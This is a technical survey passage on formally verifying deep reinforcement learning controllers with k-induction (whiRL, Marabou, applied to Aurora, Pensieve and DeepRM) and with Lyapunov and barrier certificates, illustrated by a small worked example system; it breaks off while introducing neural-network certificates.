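# Verifying deep reinforcement learning controllers with k-induction and neural Lyapunov barrier certificates

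## What has to be proved about a learned controller

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control a system by trial and error. The network takes in measurements of the current situation and outputs an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the numerical reward that follows. Researchers have trained such controllers for video streaming, Internet data traffic and, in simulation, spacecraft docking. Formal verification of such a controller means proving mathematically that it behaves correctly from every permitted starting point, including those that nobody simulated. K-induction can prove this by reasoning about a few consecutive steps of the controlled system at a time. Another way to prove it is with a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate, a second neural network whose values along any run rule out failure.

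Good training results do not prove that a controller will always behave correctly. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of training as maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A failure that occurs on very few runs barely changes this average. They trained several copies of Aurora, a controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original. They then searched for congested conditions in which a copy would fail to slow down. Although the copies earned similar rewards, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion readings for some copies, and on how high the readings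 were for others.

### Runs, safety and liveness

The controllers in question act at discrete time steps. A state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as positions and velocities. The dynamics are a function f that gives the next state from the current state and an action u. The controller, or policy, is a function π that gives the action from the state, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, state the setting in two equations, here with s for the state:

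sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ), uₜ = π(sₜ)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed-loop system, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), in which each state determines the next. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting state. In their model of computer networks, Amir and colleagues allow a state to have several successors, because a network may react in different ways to the same sending rate. A proof then has to cover all the reactions.

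A safety property holds if no run ever enters an unsafe state. Any violation is a finite run that ends in an unsafe state, so one recorded failure disproves the property. A liveness property holds if every infinite run eventually enters a goal state, so a violation is an infinite run that never reaches one. Amir and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which good states must keep recurring throughout the run. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) applies both properties to a spacecraft approaching another craft. The spacecraft must never exceed a speed limit that rises with its distance from the other craft, and it must eventually enter a square with sides of 0.7 metres around that craft.

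The reach-while-avoid task combines the two. Its definition needs a set of initial states, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states, with no unsafe state among the initial or goal states. A controller solves the task if every run that starts in the initial set

- reaches: sₜ is a goal state for some t, and
- avoids: sₜ is not an unsafe state for any t.

A run satisfies the "reach" condition if it visits the goal once, even if it leaves afterwards. The "avoid" condition applies to the whole run, including the part after that visit.

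No finite set of simulations can establish either property over a continuous set of starting states. A simulation without an accident shows safety for only one starting state and only for the steps simulated. A simulation that has not reached a goal state after a thousand steps does not refute liveness, because it might reach one at the next step. The exception is a run that returns exactly to a state it has already visited. Under a deterministic rule, the run will repeat the same loop forever, so a loop without a goal state refutes liveness.

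### A small system

An invented system, small enough to work out by hand, makes these definitions concrete. Its state is a pair (x, y), where x is a position and y is a command that the controller issued one step earlier and that has yet to take effect. At each step y becomes the new position, and the controller's output becomes the new waiting command:

(x, y) → (y, π(x)), π(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x)

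ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). For positive x, the first term is x/2 and the second is zero. For negative x, the first term is zero and the second makes the total x/2. This small neural network therefore computes π(x) = x/2 for every x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar two-neuron network, whose output always equals its input, as its running example.

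A state is initial if |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, unsafe if |x| ≥ 3 for any y, and a goal state if |x| ≤ 0.1 and |y| ≤ 0.1.

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

At step 7 the waiting command is already small enough but the position is not, and the run enters the goal at step 8. Because of the delay, each coordinate takes two steps to halve, whatever the starting state. After eight steps both coordinates are one sixteenth of their initial values, so every run from the initial set reaches the goal by step 8, and |x| never exceeds 1. The controller therefore solves the reach-while-avoid task, and any failure to prove this is a limitation of the proof method.

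Changing the weights produces each kind of failure. If both weights of 0.5 become 1, then π(x) = x and the run from (1, 1) stays at (1, 1) forever, so it is safe but never reaches the goal. If both become 2, the run is (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 4), which violates safety at step 4.

Because of the delay, a state that is not itself unsafe can have an unsafe successor. For example, the state (0, 4) is not unsafe, since its position is 0, but its successor, (4, 0), is. No run from the initial set passes through (0, 4). Someone who knows the formula for the runs can see this, but an automatic method that looks at one step at a time works without that formula.

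### What a neural network verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that either proves an input-output property of a network for every input in a region or returns a counterexample. The user supplies the network N, a precondition P on its input and a postcondition Q on its output. The property is that Q(N(z)) holds for every input z that satisfies P. The verifier tests the negation by searching for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" with that input as the counterexample, and the property is false. If it shows that there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the property is proved, provided that rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic have not made the result wrong.

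To prove that the small controller's output never exceeds 0.6 when x lies between −1 and 1, the verifier looks for an x in that range with 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x) > 0.6. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input through unchanged, or inactive and gives 0. If the first is active and the second inactive, x is at least 0 and 0.5x must exceed 0.6, so x > 1.2, which contradicts x ≤ 1. If the first is inactive and the second active, x is at most 0 but must again exceed 1.2. The remaining two combinations allow at most x = 0, where the output is 0. No case has a solution, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", and the bound of 0.6 holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. With a bound of 0.4, the first case has solutions, and the verifier might return x = 0.9, for which the output is 0.45.

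ReLU networks suit verification because, once it is fixed which neurons are active, the whole network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. But Katz and colleagues point out that a network with n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ linear sub-problems. They tested their algorithm, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as it can, and many ReLUs turn out not to matter for the property being checked. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of these networks.

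Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and is now used in much of the work on verifying learned controllers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the verifier first pushes the bounds on the input through the network. If x lies between 0.2 and 1, for instance, both neurons of the small controller have only one possible case, so no split is needed. If some neurons are still undecided, Marabou minimises a measure of how badly a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations. If the measure reaches zero, the candidate is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks the neuron with the greatest estimated influence on the measure, splits the problem into an active and an inactive branch, tightens the bounds in each and repeats the search. The property is proved when every branch has ended in a contradiction.

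Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a counterexample and checking it, without showing that there is one short enough to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is active or inactive and solve the rest with linear programming. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so keeping the controller small helps considerably with verification.

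The difficulty of verification depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. Marabou, which came second in 2023, is not among them. One benchmark is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its queries concern perturbations of particular images. The two benchmarks based on certificates for controlled systems use networks with between 275 and about 4,000 parameters. In one of these, cersyve, the properties have to hold throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions. Proofs about controllers usually need regions this large, which leave many more neurons undecided than the neighbourhood of one image does.

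### Why time is the difficulty

The properties of ACAS Xu concern single decisions. One is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Proving this does not establish where the two aircraft will be a minute later, after many more decisions, each of which depends on the consequences of the one before. Safety and liveness are properties of whole runs, but a verifier handles one function from inputs to outputs.

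The direct remedy is unrolling. Wu and colleagues explain that the user makes one copy of the controller for each time step and adds constraints so that the state and action at step t determine the state at step t + 1. This produces one large network that takes the initial state as input and outputs the final state. The query must also include the dynamics in a form the verifier accepts. File formats were also an obstacle for some time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's older standard for writing properties could not express several applications of the same network, but the version released in 2026 can.

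Bounded model checking uses such an unrolled system to look for failures within k steps. For safety, the query is whether there are states s₀, …, sₖ such that s₀ is an initial state, each state follows from the one before, and at least one of them is unsafe. If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns a complete failing run, which anyone can replay. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou found infinite loops in a robot navigation controller, using a query with k copies of the controller and the condition that the last state equal the first. Marabou found loops for some controllers where gradient-based search had found none, and the loops also occurred on the physical robot. Each loop is a violation of liveness in the finite form described above.

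An answer of "unsatisfiable" is much less useful. If the weights of the small system are changed to 2, the position cannot exceed 2 in the first three steps from the initial set, so bounded model checking with k = 3 finds no violation. With k = 4 it finds the run from (1, 1) to (4, 4). For the original controller, the answer is "unsatisfiable" at k = 3, k = 4 and every larger k we might try, but none of these answers proves safety, because each leaves step k + 1 unexamined.

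A bounded query can sometimes prove arrival. For the small system, a query for an initial state whose run stays outside the goal from step 0 to step 8 is unsatisfiable. Every run therefore reaches the goal by step 8, which proves liveness. This works only if all runs arrive by some fixed step, and that step is early enough to unroll the system that far. Amir and colleagues describe the same restriction in the first version of their tool, whiRL, which could prove properties of practical interest only under very strong assumptions, for example that runs end within a very small number of steps.

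Longer unrolling takes much more computation. Each step of the small system adds two ReLUs, so eight steps have 16 ReLUs and 65,536 combinations of cases. Almost all of these are contradictory, because the sign of x repeats every second step, but the verifier still has to rule them out. Amir and colleagues warn that copying the network can make the running time grow exponentially. Aurora's network is tiny by current standards, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A query over two consecutive steps of it took a few seconds, and a query over five steps took about 4.5 hours. The comparison is rough because the two queries concerned different properties, but unrolling alone is not a practical way to check a thousand steps, let alone all of them.

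A proof about infinite runs therefore has to come from queries that cover only a few steps. K-induction does this by starting the unrolled steps at an arbitrary state instead of an initial one. A certificate reduces the proof to conditions on single states and single steps.

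## k-induction, from hardware to learned controllers, 2000 to 2021

Ordinary induction can prove that a property P holds throughout every run. It needs two facts: P holds in every initial state, and whenever P holds in one state, it also holds in the next. K-induction assumes more in the second part, namely that P has held in the last k states. The user chooses k, and the rule then has two conditions:

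- Base case: P holds in the first k states of every run that starts in the initial set.
- Induction step: whenever P holds in k consecutive states s₀, …, sₖ₋₁, it also holds in the next state, sₖ. The state s₀ can be any state, whether or not a run ever reaches it.

If both conditions hold, P holds in every state of every run. To see why, suppose some run violates P, and let n be the first step where P fails. The base case covers steps 0 to k − 1, so n must be at least k. The k states just before step n therefore exist, and they all satisfy P. The induction step then implies that the state at step n also satisfies P, which contradicts the choice of n.

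Each condition becomes one query to a solver. The base-case query is the bounded model checking query for the first k states. The induction-step query uses k copies of the controller and the dynamics, and is satisfiable if there is a sequence in which the first k states satisfy P and the last one does not. If both queries are unsatisfiable, P holds for runs of any length. If the induction step holds for some k, it also holds for every larger k, because the assumption becomes stronger.

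The small system from the previous section follows the rule (x, y) → (y, x/2). Its runs start with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, and the safety property is |x| < 3. With k = 1, the base case holds but the induction step fails, because the state (0, 5) satisfies |x| < 3 but its successor (5, 0) does not.

With k = 2, the base case covers the first two positions of a run, which are the initial x and y. Neither exceeds 1 in size. The induction step assumes that any state (x, y) and its successor (y, x/2) both satisfy the property, so |x| < 3 and |y| < 3. The next state is (x/2, y/2), whose position is below 1.5 in size, so the step holds and the controller is safe. The state (0, 5) is no longer a counterexample, because its successor violates the assumption.

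### Origin in hardware checking

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed k-induction for digital circuits, whose states are finite lists of bits. They used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It answered their queries about circuits, as a neural network verifier answers queries about a controller. Sheeran reports in *SAT-based verification* that Stålmarck invented the basic method while listening to a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits.

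Sheeran and colleagues tried k-induction on circuit designs from Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips. Each design came in two versions, an optimised one for the chip and a behavioural description for simulation, and the property to be proved was that both always produced the same output. They call ordinary induction "depth 0", so their depth d corresponds to k = d + 1. A 64-bit counter needed k = 1 and about one second. An 11-bit counter with one, two or three pipeline stages, which delay its output, needed k = 3, 7 and 11 respectively, and the proofs took 46, 283 and 526 seconds.

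The waiting command in the small system is a delay of the same kind. If a command took d steps to arrive instead of one, the proof would need k = d + 1, because the assumption must bound the position and all d waiting commands. Sheeran and colleagues observe that the longest chain of delay elements in a circuit is usually a lower bound on the depth needed. They recommend starting at that depth, because failed attempts at low depths take much longer than the final successful one. A proof can also be slow when the depth needed is small. An 11-bit counter that could load a new value at any clock tick needed only k = 1, but the proof took 49 minutes.

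### When the induction step fails for a true property

A counterexample to the base case is a real failing run, but a counterexample to the induction step may start from a state that no run reaches, such as (0, 5) in the small system. A failed induction step therefore leaves the property undecided. Unreachable states can be very common. One of the Xilinx circuits, a 1,000-bit Johnson counter, passes through only 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

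The simplest remedy is to increase k. A longer assumption excludes more unreachable states, but each increment of k adds another copy of the controller to the query. For the Johnson counter, k = 3 was enough, and the proof took 44 seconds.

Another option is to strengthen the property with an invariant. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, define an invariant as a condition that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves. In the small system, "|x| < 3 and |y| < 3" is an invariant, although |x| < 3 alone is not. The next position is y, which is below 3 in size, and the next waiting command is x/2, which is below 1.5 in size. The strengthened property therefore passes with k = 1. Someone has to think of the condition |y| < 3, whereas with k = 2 it follows automatically, since y is the position one step later. Amir and colleagues point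 out that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it for every system.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, describes a method that constructs a much simpler control program and finds an inductive invariant for that program instead of for the neural network. The program then runs alongside the network and overrides unsafe decisions. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons produced 60 unsafe cases in 1,000 simulated runs on its own and none with the program, which intervened 65 times. The safety guarantee applies only to the network and the program together.

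Sheeran and colleagues also required that no state occur twice in the sequence. This helps when a state can have several successors. Suppose an unreachable state A satisfies P and can be followed by either itself or an unsafe state B. The sequence A, A, …, A, B then makes the induction step fail for every k. If states may not repeat, the longest such sequence is A, B, and the step holds with k = 2. The proof remains sound because the shortest failing run never visits a state twice. A finite system has only finitely many sequences without repeats, so the method eventually proves or refutes each of its safety properties.

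The k needed for a proof can be very large. Lecture slides from TU Graz, *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), give the example of a program that counts from 0 up to n and then returns to 0. The property to prove is that the counter stays below n + 1. Unrolling the program until every sequence without repeated states from the initial state has been covered proves this in about n steps. Ordinary induction needs only one step, because a counter at n goes to 0 and a lower counter rises to at most n. Requiring all states to be different also makes the query larger, since a sequence of n states needs on the order of n² inequalities.

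Forbidding repeated states helps little for most learned controllers. Under deterministic dynamics, a sequence that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever. If its first k states all satisfy P and include a repeat, it never violates P, so forbidding repeats rules out no counterexamples to the induction step. And when the states are continuous, a sequence can go on indefinitely without repeating.

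The problem appears if the controller in the small system doubles x instead of halving it. If (0, 0) is the only initial state, the only run stays there, so |x| < 3 always holds. But a sequence that starts at (3/2ᵐ, 0) keeps |x| below 3 until step 2m, when x reaches 3, and it never repeats a state. For any k, a large enough m therefore makes the induction step fail. The invariant "x = 0 and y = 0" solves the problem, because every step preserves it.

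### Two routes to liveness

K-induction in this form proves safety. For liveness, Amir and colleagues use a query for k consecutive states outside the goal:

∃ s₁, …, sₖ such that sᵢ₊₁ follows from sᵢ for every i < k, and no sᵢ is a goal state.

The query encodes a sequence of k consecutive states outside the goal, starting from any state. If it is unsatisfiable, any k consecutive states include a goal state, so every infinite run reaches the goal and keeps returning to it. No base case is necessary, because a run that violates liveness would contain arbitrarily long stretches outside the goal.

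In the small system, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1 and |y| ≤ 0.1. If the sequence can start anywhere in the plane, the query is satisfiable for every k, because a run that starts far enough away takes more than k steps to reach the goal. The proof therefore needs an invariant, such as |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. Every run that starts in this region reaches the goal by step 8, so the query becomes unsatisfiable at k = 9, with eight steps of the system unrolled.

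A ranking function can make the query much shorter. It is a quantity r that is bounded below and, from every state outside the goal, falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 within k steps. If a run never reached the goal, r would eventually fall below its bound, which is impossible. The minimum fall has to be fixed because r could otherwise fall by ever smaller amounts and level off before the run reached the goal.

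For the small system, r = |x| + |y| is a suitable choice and is never negative. After one step r equals |y| + |x|/2, so it has fallen by |x|/2. This is zero if x = 0, so the proof fails with k = 1. After two steps the state is (x/2, y/2) and r has halved. Outside the goal at least one coordinate exceeds 0.1 in size, so r is above 0.1 and falls by more than 0.05 over two steps. Runs from the initial set start with r at most 2, so they reach the goal within 80 steps. This bound is loose, since the true maximum is 8, but the query covers two steps instead of eight, and the result holds for every starting state in the plane.

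Mandal and colleagues used this kind of k-step argument in their 2024 work on spacecraft docking, and k-inductive barrier functions relax safety certificates in a similar way.

### whiRL and its search for violations

The first applications to deep reinforcement learning were in computer networking. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, a 2019 workshop paper by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, reported preliminary results. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, these covered only paths and loops of the shortest possible length, which means checking a single decision. Eliyahu and colleagues then built whiRL, a tool that unrolls a controller and its environment for k steps and passes the result to Marabou.

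Eliyahu and colleagues studied Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. Pensieve chooses the resolution of each four-second chunk of a streamed video, and DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to the processors and memory of a computing cluster. They adapted all three controllers for verification. Aurora's original network used hyperbolic tangents, which Marabou did not support, so they replaced these with ReLUs and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. They made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic, whereas the originals choose their actions at random from a probability distribution.

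In whiRL, a state is the network's input. For Aurora, this consists of three measurements taken after each of its last ten rate changes. The next state drops the oldest set of measurements and adds a new one. Where the transitions are too complex to describe exactly, whiRL deliberately uses a model that allows every real transition and some impossible ones. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is therefore still reliable, but a counterexample may contain a transition that never occurs in practice.

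Eliyahu and colleagues treated every state of Aurora as an initial state, since a congestion controller should work under any conditions it encounters. This removes the usual difficulty with the induction step, because no state in the model is unreachable. It also means that safety can be checked one decision at a time, because a run can start in any bad state.

To check liveness, whiRL searches for loops that never pass through a goal state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite run can also avoid the goal without repeating a state, and that bounded model checking cannot detect such a run.

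### whiRL 2.0 and its proofs

Amir and colleagues added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool runs a bounded search for a violation, then a k-induction query. It stops if the search finds a violation, the induction query proves the property, or time runs out. Otherwise it increases k by 1. The table compares the main results for Aurora and Pensieve, with a dash where the later paper reports no k-induction result.

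| Property | Bounded search: Eliyahu and colleagues | k-induction: Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent conditions: eventually changes its rate | no violation for k ≤ 10 | – |
| Aurora, excellent conditions: eventually increases its rate | violation at k = 2 | proved with k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora, heavy losses: decreases its rate at once | violation at k = 1 | – |
| Aurora, heavy losses: eventually decreases its rate | no violation for k ≤ 8, timeout at k = 9 and 10 | proved with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
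| Pensieve, fast downloads: does not keep choosing the lowest resolution | violations for k = 2 to 8 | – |
| Pensieve, slow downloads: does not keep choosing a high resolution | no violation for k = 2 to 8 | a related property proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes |

The proof for heavy losses covers poor network conditions in which delays stay close to their minimum while the sending ratio, the rate at which data leaves the sender divided by the rate at which it arrives, is at least 2. This can happen on a link with very little buffer space, where excess packets are lost instead of waiting. All ten sets of past measurements must meet these conditions. Any state in which they do not counts as a goal state, so the property does not restrict Aurora's behavior there. The proof with k = 5 therefore means that, while these conditions last, Aurora reduces its rate at least once in any five consecutive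 decisions. The proof does not cover congestion that shows up as growing delays.

The two papers contradict each other on excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues found a case in which Aurora repeatedly reduced its rate until it reached the minimum, then stayed there. Amir and colleagues report proving that it eventually increases its rate. Any loop without an increase contains two consecutive states without one, which a proof with k = 2 rules out. The results cannot both be right for the same network and the same numerical ranges. The networks may have come from different training runs, or the limits for "excellent" may have differed.

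The proof may instead have concerned the weaker property that Aurora eventually changes its rate. Amir and colleagues say that the two properties they proved were formulated in the work on the first whiRL, which could not verify them. This fits the weaker property better, since the first whiRL had found no violation of it, but the formal statement in their appendix requires the rate to increase. The result for heavy losses is more certain.

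The result for Pensieve is also narrower than the informal property, which is that Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow. The formal version requires only that the network never rank the highest resolution first. The query fixes the buffer at four seconds of video and the previous chunk at the second-lowest resolution. It also gives all eight recorded downloads the same duration, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the proof does not cover slow downloads of different lengths.

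Such restrictions avoid a difficulty that Eliyahu and colleagues describe. The network receives both download times and throughputs, and few verifiers support the non-linear relationship between them. Fixing one of them removes the problem. The Pensieve result is also not much of a test of k-induction, since k = 1 involves only individual decisions, and Aurora's five-step proof is a better test.

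### Searching for invariants and ignoring inputs

Amir and colleagues added a semi-automatic search for invariants to whiRL 2.0. The user specifies an output property and marks the relevant inputs, and the tool uses binary search to look for the bound at which the verifier's answer changes from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable". For example, given the controller π(x) = x/2 with x between −1 and 1, the verifier might already have found an output above 0.4 and proved that none is above 0.6. The next query tests whether any output exceeds the midpoint, 0.5. It is unsatisfiable, so the maximum lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Each query halves the remaining interval. The method depends on the answers being monotonic. If no output exceeds 0.5, for instance, none can exceed 0.6.

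Aurora sometimes reduces its rate under excellent conditions, when it should increase it. One search finds a limit that these reductions never reach, and the user chooses how far the delays may deviate from ideal conditions and how precise the answer should be. In a second search, for heavy losses, the user sets an upper limit on the sending ratio, and the tool looks for the lowest starting point of a range within which Aurora always slows down. Both searches finish within a few seconds. The second revealed the differences between Aurora's equally rewarded copies. For some copies, the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest in every violation that the verifier returned.

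These bounds describe single decisions and hold for every input in the stated ranges, so a user can add them as known facts at each step of a longer query where the inputs lie in those ranges. They do not generally describe a region that the closed-loop system never leaves, which an inductive proof of safety needs. The search is semi-automatic because a person still has to choose the form of the bound.

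Input abstraction simplifies a query by letting inputs that the user considers irrelevant take any permitted value. If the simplified query is unsatisfiable, the property holds for the original system. If it is satisfiable, the counterexample may not be possible in the original system, so the tool checks the original query.

This worked well for DeepRM, for which Amir and colleagues did not use k-induction. Their cluster had 10 processors, 10 units of memory and a queue of five jobs. DeepRM should wait when no resources are free, but Eliyahu and colleagues had found cases in which it selected a job anyway. Amir and colleagues let the resource usage take any value and proved, in a few seconds, that with five identical jobs in the queue DeepRM always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting. With such a queue, DeepRM therefore never ranks waiting first, however busy the cluster is, so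 the earlier counterexamples were typical.

### How the cost grows with k

Eliyahu and colleagues state that unrolling a network with n neurons for k steps raises the worst-case number of combinations from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora has 48 ReLUs, so five copies have 240. The overlap between successive states helps offset this growth. Five inputs contain 150 numbers, but only 42 are independent because each state shares nine of its ten sets of measurements with the one before.

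The first whiRL's search for loops under heavy losses gives the clearest measurements of how query time grows with k, because the network and the property stay the same. The queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 the tool returned no answer within 24 hours. For Pensieve, which has a larger network, the time rose from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

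K-induction is also subject to this growth, but a smaller k can be enough. The loop search at k = 8 ruled out only loops that fit into eight states, whereas the k-induction query at k = 5 for the corresponding property covered every infinite run.

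## Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions, up to 2023

The proof that the small system reaches its goal used the ranking function |x| + |y|, but it had to consider two steps at a time. A reach-avoid certificate is a function that decreases at every step outside the goal and separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, so checking it needs no unrolling. Control theorists first developed certificates for continuous-time systems, and most learned certificates up to 2023 were also for such systems.

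### Lyapunov functions

In continuous time, the closed-loop system is a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), where x is now the whole state. Suppose that 0 is an equilibrium, which means that f(0) = 0 and a system that starts there stays there. A Lyapunov function for this equilibrium is a differentiable function V from states to numbers with three properties:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
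- dV/dt < 0 at every state other than 0.

Here dV/dt is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals ∇V(x)·f(x), the dot product of V's gradient and the system's velocity. This product depends only on the current state, so checking the third property does not require solving the differential equation.

V is like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum hangs still. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), explains that V must approach 0 because it keeps decreasing but cannot fall below 0. Runs that start near the equilibrium therefore stay near it and converge to it, which is known as asymptotic stability.

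An asymptotically stable system may never reach its equilibrium. For example, dx/dt = −x has the Lyapunov function V = x², since dV/dt = −2x², but from a nonzero start its runs approach 0 without ever reaching it. Asymptotic stability doesn't guarantee safety either, because a run can travel a long way before it returns, as Chang, Roohi and Gao point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020).

A safety proof requires a sublevel set, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ β for some number β. If this set lies inside the region where the three properties hold, no run can leave the set, because V would first have to rise above β. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) stress in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* that a Lyapunov function alone shows only that some region of attraction exists, from which all runs converge. Proving convergence from a given initial set also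 requires finding a β whose sublevel set contains that initial set.

### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, addressed safety directly. Their barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

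A run starts where B is at most 0 and would have to cross the surface B = 0 to become unsafe. The third condition is meant to rule out this crossing without the need to compute which states the system can reach.

Their first example has two state variables and an uncertain coefficient between 0.9 and 1.1. Runs start in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). A degree-four barrier certificate proved safety for all time. Computing the reachable states up to some fixed time could not have given an exact proof, because when the coefficient is 1, the initial disc contains an equilibrium at (√3, 0), and runs that start close to it can take arbitrarily long to move away.

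As printed, the third condition is slightly too weak. Take the system dx/dt = 1 with initial state −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1 and B(x) = x³. The first two conditions hold. The third also holds, because B is flat at the barrier x = 0, so dB/dt = 3x² is 0 there. But the run crosses the barrier and reaches the unsafe state 1 after two units of time. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*) and Edwards and colleagues exclude this case by requiring dB/dt < 0 on the barrier.

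The certificates that Prajna and Jadbabaie computed do not have this flaw. Their search requires dB/dt ≤ −λ(x)·B(x) throughout the region for some polynomial λ, which keeps B from becoming positive. The simplest version sets λ = 0, so B may not rise anywhere. It is easier to solve but proves less. In an example with a controller that switches on and off, the aim was to show that one variable never exceeds 5 in magnitude under disturbances of up to 1. With λ = 0, the proof covered only disturbances of up to 0.005. Alternating between searching for λ and searching for B raised this limit to 0.625 and then to 1.

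### Why the older methods needed polynomials

Finding V or B is the hard part. For a long time, engineers designed certificates by hand for each system, often from physical intuition about energy. Sum-of-squares optimisation automated the search for polynomial certificates. It uses the fact that a polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)². A computer can search for such decompositions by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

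The same idea handles conditions that apply only in part of the state space. Suppose the unsafe set is the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0, for some polynomial g. The program searches for a polynomial B, a sum of squares σ and a number ε > 0 such that B − ε − σg is also a sum of squares. At an unsafe state, σg is at least 0, so B is at least ε and therefore positive.

All these expressions have to be polynomials. dB/dt = ∇B·f is a polynomial for every polynomial B only if the dynamics f are polynomial too. A controller built from ReLUs or hyperbolic tangents does not meet this requirement. As workarounds, Prajna and Jadbabaie mention replacing non-polynomial terms with new variables or enclosing the system in a polynomial one that allows more behaviour. The second makes proofs harder to find because the certificate must also cover behaviour that never occurs. Research on the first continues,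 for example in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026).

Chang and colleagues cite proofs that even some simple stable systems with polynomial dynamics have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Prajna and Jadbabaie expected their method to scale well because, for fixed degrees, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But Dawson and colleagues judge that it scales poorly in practice. To write a polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares, the program needs a 6 × 6 matrix for two variables and a 66 × 66 matrix for ten.

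Finally, semidefinite programs return rounded numbers, which may violate the conditions slightly. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, therefore call these methods unsound unless a separate exact check follows. The tool *Pegasus* (2020) runs an exact check after rounding the coefficients. When Chang and colleagues checked sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions for their own test systems, only the one for an inverted pendulum passed. They report that simulated runs still escaped the region defined by that function. A correct Lyapunov function makes this impossible, so the region in the simulation was probably larger than the one that passed the check.

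### Neural networks as certificates

Chang and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a neural network, which avoids polynomial approximations of the dynamics. Training adjusts V and the controller together to reduce a penalty over N sampled states:

L = (1/N)·Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt at xᵢ)] + V(0)²

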